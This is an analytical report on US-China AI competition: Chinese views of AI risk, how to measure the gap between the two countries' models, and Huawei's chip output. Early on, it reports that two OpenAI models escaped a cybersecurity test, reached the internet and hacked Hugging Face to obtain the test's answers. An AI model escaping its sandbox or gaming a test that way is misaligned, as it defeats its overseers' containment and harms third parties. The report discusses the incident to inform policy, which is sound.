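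It's less clear that authoritarian government is the cause. DeepSeek is younger and has far less compute than its American rivals, and it may have spent less on safeguards. The propaganda result has a more obvious political explanation, because Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A developer that can train a model to avoid forbidden political topics can probably also train it to refuse dangerous requests, if it wants to or the government insists.

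American developers have had serious accidents of their own. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, reached the internet and hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. An article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, used the incident to criticize Washington. The article, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言 [Zhong Yan], 2026), argues that American policy follows the market and pays too little attention to safety.

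OpenAI reported what its models had done, though, and outsiders could then investigate. If a Chinese lab had a similar accident, the public might never hear of it. The shortage of known Chinese incidents is therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs are safer.

The danger of losing control also doesn't depend much on who builds the AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could harm everyone, including the country that made it. In the 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that AI that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043. Anthropic replies that a large American lead would leave more time for precautions and make it easier to influence AI safety in China. Ding is not convinced that a large lead makes AI safer, and points out that tighter chip controls would make the two countries less likely to cooperate on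 safety.

### What Chinese authorities say and do about AI risk

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some respects. According to Martin, public-facing AI services must register and pass a government security review before launch. In September 2026 the country's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework has no legal force.

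Much of this regulation protects the Communist Party. In the same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay listing six main risks from AI. The first was the threat to China's political system and official ideology, including from "hostile forces" that use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. In a Chinese document, "AI safety" may therefore refer to censorship. But a government that inspects models for political reasons could use the same officials and powers to check them for other dangers.

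In November 2026, the official journal *Qiushi* printed *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) writes in it that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

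The essay does not call for slower development, and it may not signal a change of policy. Two months earlier, Beijing had rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that China dismissed American warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering" and was more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart. Most likely, Chinese authorities take AI risks seriously but, like the Trump administration, don't want to slow down because of them.

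### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China clearly wants to lead in AI. Chen, in an essay translated by Cowhig (2026), calls AI a new arena for rivalry among the major powers and wants the whole country's resources mobilised behind it. But a country can want the world's best AI industry without trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. China's main national programme, "AI Plus", is largely about using AI in science, factories, consumer products, public services and government.

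Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and conduct don't make it obvious that the country is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these actors probably believe the story, that others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

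China's open-weight releases suggest that its government isn't seeking sole possession of a decisive technology, because it would then probably not let its companies give their best models away. But some Chinese developers now talk openly about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. A secret government project could also exist without leaving any public trace.

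On the public evidence, China is competing hard to lead in AI, but there is little sign of a state project to reach superintelligence first. China could start one if its leaders became convinced that the United States had one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States would not slow AI down or cooperate with China on it, because "we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Two months later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed to work on "joint guardrails". American policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips for China.

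### How the United States looks from Beijing

Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He worries that some countries can now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, but he does not say that anyone has used the two models against China. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared Mythos to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" and said that China was still sharpening its swords.

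Chinese writers also describe export controls as aggression. The *Qiushi* essay accuses "individual countries" of turning AI into a security issue and a tool, splitting the global supply chain and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It says they have widened the gap between rich and poor countries and eroded trust between the great powers, which makes it harder to agree on limits for military AI. In remarks published by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Fudan professor Cai Cuihong says the last three American administrations all treated China as their most important competitor in AI.

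In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, another Chinese commentator, Zhou Li (周, 2026), cites foreign media reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Zhou also sees the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a sign of deep conflict inside the American government over who controls AI.

These accounts serve Chinese interests. They leave out China's own hacking, and the complaints about export controls are partly an attempt to get the restricted chips. But many of the facts are correct. The United States has stronger models, tries to limit China's models, and hasn't promised to accept restrictions on its own use of AI.

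### Separating intention from capability

Chen and Anthropic reason about Mythos in much the same way, and neither needs evidence of a plan to attack. Chen worries about an attack on China because an American company has a powerful hacking tool, and Anthropic worries about an attack on the United States if the same tool were in Chinese hands.

Planners have a good reason to judge a rival government by its capabilities: its leader can change intentions in a day, while data centres or a chip industry take years to build. A planner who waits for proof of hostile intent may get it too late. But if two countries treat every capability as a threat, each will always find the other hostile. An assessor does better to estimate separately what a government could do and what it would choose to do, using different evidence for each. Chips, models and tested weapons are evidence of capability. Useful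 evidence of intentions includes military orders and doctrine, what officials tell each other in private, and how the government has used the advantages it already has.

That last kind of evidence has limits too. The detentions in Xinjiang show that Chinese leaders will use surveillance technology for mass repression at home, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the same leaders would risk a nuclear war to dominate other great powers.

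A common error in judging intentions is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the other side thinks as we do. On September 19, 1962, American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because it had never taken such a risk abroad, but the missiles were already arriving. An American who talks to AI researchers in San Francisco every day could make this mistake by assuming that Chinese leaders also expect superintelligence soon, or that they mean the same thing by "safety" as those researchers do.

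The opposite error is to treat the worst case as the likely one. In the late 1950s, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By 1961 it had deployed four. The fear of a "missile gap" helped justify a large American build-up, which then gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more missiles.

Assessors can guard against both errors by asking how well a piece of evidence separates the possible explanations. Suppose an assessor starts with a 30% chance that China is racing to superintelligence, then learns that Chinese companies are buying every advanced chip they can get. That might be 95% likely if China is racing, but 85% likely if it only wants a strong AI industry, so the estimate should rise only to about 32%. Suppose the assessor instead learns that the government has moved the country's best AI researchers into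 a secret laboratory. If that is 40% likely in a race and 5% likely otherwise, the estimate should rise from 30% to about 77%.

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why much of the usual evidence is weak. Large chip orders, patriotic speeches and military interest in AI would all appear whether or not China was racing. It would be stronger evidence if top researchers suddenly stopped publishing, or if the army took control of the biggest data centres. It would be weaker evidence if Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models, because they could be doing so to make money, as American companies already do.

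## Measuring how far behind a rival's models are

In 2026, published estimates of how far China's AI models trail American ones ranged from nothing to most of a year. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, a day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In December, the Chinese business site Huxiu reported an 18-point gap between the two countries' best models on a widely used index, in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), whose title asks whether the gap has widened again.

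Most of these figures are reasonable measurements of different things. Some are in months, some in percentages and some in points, and they come from different tests.

"Months behind" can mean two things, which the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and nearly all published figures are of this kind. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In July, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind looking backward. On the trend lines, however, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its release.

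### Turning test scores into months

Calculating a lag requires putting models of different ages on one scale, even though they were often given different tests. CAISI and Epoch AI both do this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

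p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ, succeeds half the time. In general, if a model succeeds with probability p, its odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities.

To compare the two countries, CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It expressed capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so a lead of D points multiplies the odds by 3^(D/200).

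On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, so it should succeed about 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds is probably between 10 and 16.

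The same lead looks quite different on easier and harder tasks.

| V4 Pro's success rate on a task | GPT-5.5's expected success rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 11% | 10 |
| 10% | 58% | 48 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

Someone who saw only the easy tasks would think the models were nearly equal.

Real results don't follow the formula exactly. On FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A single capability score averages over differences like these, so it can be a poor guide to any one skill.

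The last step is to convert the gap in points into a gap in time. CAISI draws a trend line through each country's best models and measures the time between the lines. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

Epoch AI uses much the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For each day since 2023, it measures how long ago the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old.

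### Which tests to count

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's results show why its assessment differed from DeepSeek's.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
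| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro is roughly level with Opus 4.6 on the first three tests, as DeepSeek's figures suggest, but well behind it on the last three.

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out benchmarks, meaning that their questions are kept private so developers can't train on them. DeepSeek's V4 Pro may have done better on public benchmarks because it had seen their questions, or many like them, in training. But it also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which come from an outside training platform and which CAISI doesn't list as held out. So part of the explanation may be that it really is weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed the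 same pattern when CAISI tested it in late 2025. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56%, against 67% for the older Claude Opus 4.

American developers choose flattering tests too. Stanford HAI notes that independent testers have often found lower scores than developers reported, and that Meta faced criticism for using specialised variants of Llama 4 to rank higher. Meta disputed claims that it had trained on test questions. Some public tests are also flawed. One review found that up to 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, were invalid.

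Outsiders can't check private tests. CAISI, which is not a neutral party, built PortBench itself and hasn't yet published a full description of it. A flaw in the test could favour American models even if nobody intended it. The result also depends on how the tests are weighted. With five equally weighted domains, the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst would carry half the total weight of the nine tests in CAISI's evaluation.

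CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, gave every model comparable budgets and software, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but a weaker one to the charge that CAISI favours kinds of task on which earlier Chinese models had already done badly.

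The best check is a comparison with someone else's measurements. Epoch AI, a private research institute that uses a different mix of tests, also puts V4 Pro close to GPT-5, with ECI scores of 149.2 and 150.0. But it gives higher scores to two Chinese models that came out earlier in April, Kimi K2.6 (151.0) and GLM-5.1 (150.9). By those scores, the best Chinese model was five to six months behind. Eight months therefore looks about right for DeepSeek but somewhat too long for China as a whole.

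Kimi K3 revived the argument. According to scaling01, Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none seriously tested advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports results from tests that others chose. Voters ranked K3's web pages first, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

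### Percentages and points

Stanford HAI's much-quoted 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

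That percentage means very little, because the zero on this kind of scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the voting results would be the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. It makes more sense to convert the gap into votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

So the two models were close, according to people who chatted with them. But both models can answer most questions people ask a chatbot well, and voters also reward style. Stanford HAI adds that developers may be able to test several variants privately and learn what Arena's voters like.

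China Daily's 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which had put the gap at 15% early in the year and 9% in May. It attributed the latest fall to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September. Less than three weeks after China Daily's article, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index. An updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, according to Yang (2026) in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. That is a gap of 45%, but American models had not pulled that far ahead in three weeks.

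Artificial Analysis's index is a weighted average of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company reports that the best open-weight model trails the leader by 12 points on the new version of the index, up from 3 on the old one. This is roughly the gap between US and Chinese models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Most of the increase came from changes to the tests. Tests that are private or have held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 45% according to Huxiu. Four tests of complex agent work make up 55%. On one of these, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

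Scores from different versions of the tests are not comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points. By October the tests had become harder, so the newer Opus 5.5 took first place with only 58.

The later part of the trend is better evidence because the tests stayed essentially the same. By Huxiu's count, the best American score on version 5 rose from 58 to 65 between late October and December 8, as Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47, with MiniMax-M4. The gap grew from 12 points to 18, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took all the top ten places.

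Even so, the 18-point gap doesn't show how far behind the rival is in time. The top American score had just risen seven points in six weeks, and at that pace 18 points would take about three and a half months. Those six weeks saw an unusual burst of releases, so the true lag is probably longer, but the growth in points alone isn't enough to determine it. Artificial Analysis has also launched a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to track models over time on one scale and is better suited to measuring the lag. Artificial Analysis's *AI Trends* page charts that index by country.

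The main index has some limits as a comparison of countries. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as mainly a text-based test in English, so it would miss any advantage Chinese models have in Chinese. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge one test of office work, which makes up 15% of the total. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge favouring its own developer's models, but none of the judges is Chinese.

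### Release dates, hidden models and budgets

A lag calculated from release dates grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. By Epoch's scores, China was seven to eight months behind on July 15, 2026. The next day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the lag fell to four to five months. Both figures were correct, so a writer could make the lag look longer or shorter by choosing the date.

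Release dates can also understate the gap, because developers use models internally before releasing them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, but the company didn't announce it until April 7. If an American developer finishes a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese developer takes one month, a Chinese model released five months after the American one is really seven months behind. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month in this way, and suspects that American developers were holding back their best models when K3 appeared.

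Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. The gap that matters in a race to build the first superintelligence is the one between the best internal models, and there is no public measure of it.

A model's score also depends on how many tokens (short pieces of text) it can use on each task. A model that can write out millions of words of reasoning, try several approaches and check its work will usually do better than the same model on a tight limit. CAISI capped each model at the equivalent of one million tokens per task on PortBench and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. It says its limits probably help explain why its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that all of K3's published scores came from its maximum effort setting, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests.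 He estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six.

The size of the gap also depends on what the models cost to run. In April, V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Huxiu reported that by December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. For a state short of chips, a model that needs five times the resources is much further behind than its score suggests, though the difference matters little to someone who needs an answer to one hard question.

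### Choosing a measure

| Question | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How far behind is the country overall? | The lag in months on a scale such as the ECI, using each country's best model |
| How good is a new model at tasks its developer couldn't prepare for? | Held-out tests, such as PortBench |
| Which model would ordinary users prefer? | Arena votes |
| Which model is best for demanding office or software work today? | The Artificial Analysis index, within a single version |
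| When will a rival reach a capability that the leader has now? | The forward gap, with a wide margin of error |

To measure how far behind a rival is in a specific dangerous capability, a test of that capability is better than any general index. For example, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind frontier closed models in hacking.

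The lag between two countries' best models also does not show how many good developers each country has. Gul argues that no single Chinese company may ever overtake the American leaders on every measure, but that different companies could lead in different fields, as ByteDance does with its Seedance video generator. Text-based indexes would not measure that lead.

### The gap through 2025 and 2026

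Epoch's scores, which run to August 2026, give one consistent measure of the lag over time. In each row below, the best Chinese model at the time scored between two leading American models. The longer lag is the time since the release of the American model it had passed, and the shorter lag is the time since the release of the one still ahead of it.

| Release | Best Chinese model | American models just below and above it | Lag on release day, in months |
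|---|---|---|---:|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini, o1 | 1–4 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3–4 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | about 8 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 6–8 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5–6 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5–6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4–5 |

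These are the lowest values, because each comes from a day when a Chinese developer had just released a model. They are also uncertain, since Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would allow a lag of about three to eight months.

The overall trend is still fairly clear. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought China close to the frontier in early 2025. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) supports this, putting the American lead at under three months, down from more than a year. The United States then advanced faster, and by the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. China narrowed the gap again in the first half of 2026. It was about 6.6 ECI points behind the leader in early December 2025 and 5.2 behind when Kimi K3 came out, so the shorter lag wasn't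 just a result of when models were released.

The Chinese lag in 2026 was probably shortest in July. Between late October and early December, the best American models improved a good deal on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese models barely improved. It is hard to say how many months that added to the lag, but most of the evidence is consistent with a lag of six to eight months at the end of 2026. One strong Chinese release could immediately cut it by two or three months.

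## Counting the AI chips a rival can make

China's best AI models may be only six to eight months behind America's, but its chips are years behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia. Huawei doesn't publish full production figures, so analysts estimate its output from the silicon and memory that go into the chips, or from the data centres where the chips end up.

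### From wafers to working chips

Factories print chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across, and cut each wafer into pieces called dies. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two large logic dies, which do the calculations, with several stacks of memory. Analysts estimate output by multiplying the number of wafers by the number of logic dies per wafer and by the yield, the share of dies that work, then dividing by the number of logic dies in each chip.

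Large dies cut output in two ways. Fewer fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is

Y = e^(−DA),

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 12%.

The formula helps to explain an odd choice by Huawei, which gave its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, much smaller dies than the 910C. With the defect density from Epoch's example, the two designs compare like this:

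| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |

The real yields are secret, so only the pattern matters. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

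The supply of wafers sets only an upper limit on chip production, because every chip also needs memory. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies that year but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it would not have enough memory. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports this estimate alongside his own in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

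### Converting chips to a common unit

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. These counts understate Nvidia's lead in computing power, because its average chip can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's. Analysts therefore convert both totals into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same total peak speed.

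An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 H100e. The 910C doesn't support that format, so Epoch compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers instead, which gives about 0.76. Applying these rates to Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output gives:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
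|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| All Huawei | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 868,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5,900,000 | 3.9 | 23,000,000 |

Epoch's own estimate of Huawei's total is 880,000 H100 equivalents, or 3.8% of Nvidia's. The share reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range. This comparison leaves out other chip designers in both countries. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute production, so China's total might be 1.1 million H100 equivalents. In the United States, Google and Amazon also design AI chips.

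ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but warns that peak speed is an incomplete measure of a chip's performance. To write each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it often sits idle while they arrive. Huawei trails Nvidia by much less in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move this data, than in arithmetic speed. Its Ascend 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second, while Nvidia's B300 can move 8.

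Software makes Huawei's position worse. Nvidia's programming tools are far more mature, so its customers get more of their chips' theoretical speed. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed 60% as well as an Nvidia H100, compared with 76% based on the chips' specifications.

### What limits Chinese production

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints a fine layer in several passes, which is slower and leaves more room for error.

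SMIC has still improved, but its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reports that a teardown of an N+3 phone chip found real gains in density but a significant gap in efficiency. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser, and thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that could generate extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet made a working chip.

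SMIC's yields and capacity are a second limit. Chipmakers name each generation of technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. SMIC produces mainly at the 7 nm level or older. Kumar and Sahu, in *Where Are They Now*, put the yield of its 5 nm process at about 20%, far too low to be commercial. Its 7 nm lines can't easily make up the difference. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company was raising its prices.

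The tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs, which use slower memory that is suited to processing a user's prompt but not to generating the answer.

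Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a very low base. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue rose 613% from a year earlier. But the company attributes part of the increase to higher prices during a memory shortage, and most memory chips aren't HBM.

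More memory won't be enough to close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch splits the gap into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, the sums would be:

- 2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200 times the output.
- 2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100 times the output.

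Huawei's memory supply would catch up considerably, but Nvidia's chips would improve so much that Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### How earlier estimates turned out

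McGuire made two forecasts in December 2025. In the median case, Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027, when it would produce 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. In the high case, Huawei would make twice as many chips each year but would still produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027.

The high case was closer for 2025. The market research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China that year, according to *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026) from the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. Epoch estimates 800,000. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department had said China would make only 200,000, but the department runs the export controls and had an interest in showing that they worked.

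McGuire also has a position to defend, since he argues that the controls should stay. But his conclusion doesn't depend on a low chip count, because Huawei is far behind even in his high case. The 2025 total also included weaker 910B chips, and Huawei made many of its chips with foreign dies and memory that it can't easily replace.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate China's chipmaking ability. Nvidia wants to be allowed to sell to China, and its case is better if Huawei is already a strong competitor. Huawei wants customers, and in 2025 one of its executives said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch doesn't sell chips, but it relies on the companies' specifications and on SemiAnalysis's estimates of memory production, so errors in those would carry over into its own estimates.

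### Counting from the finished data centres

Satellite images provide a partly independent check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye, who write for Epoch AI, estimated how many chips Huawei runs at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* starts with the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. From the type, size and number of cooling units, it estimates that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. Three were operating by August, and the paper estimates that they used about 170 megawatts, allowing for empty racks.

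Cottier and Bye then assumed that the racks in each building held the models Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. That gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in all, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100e, so Horinger has about 7% as much.

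Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has computing power equivalent to 123,000 H100 chips, or 11% of Colossus 2's. It projects that the campus will reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

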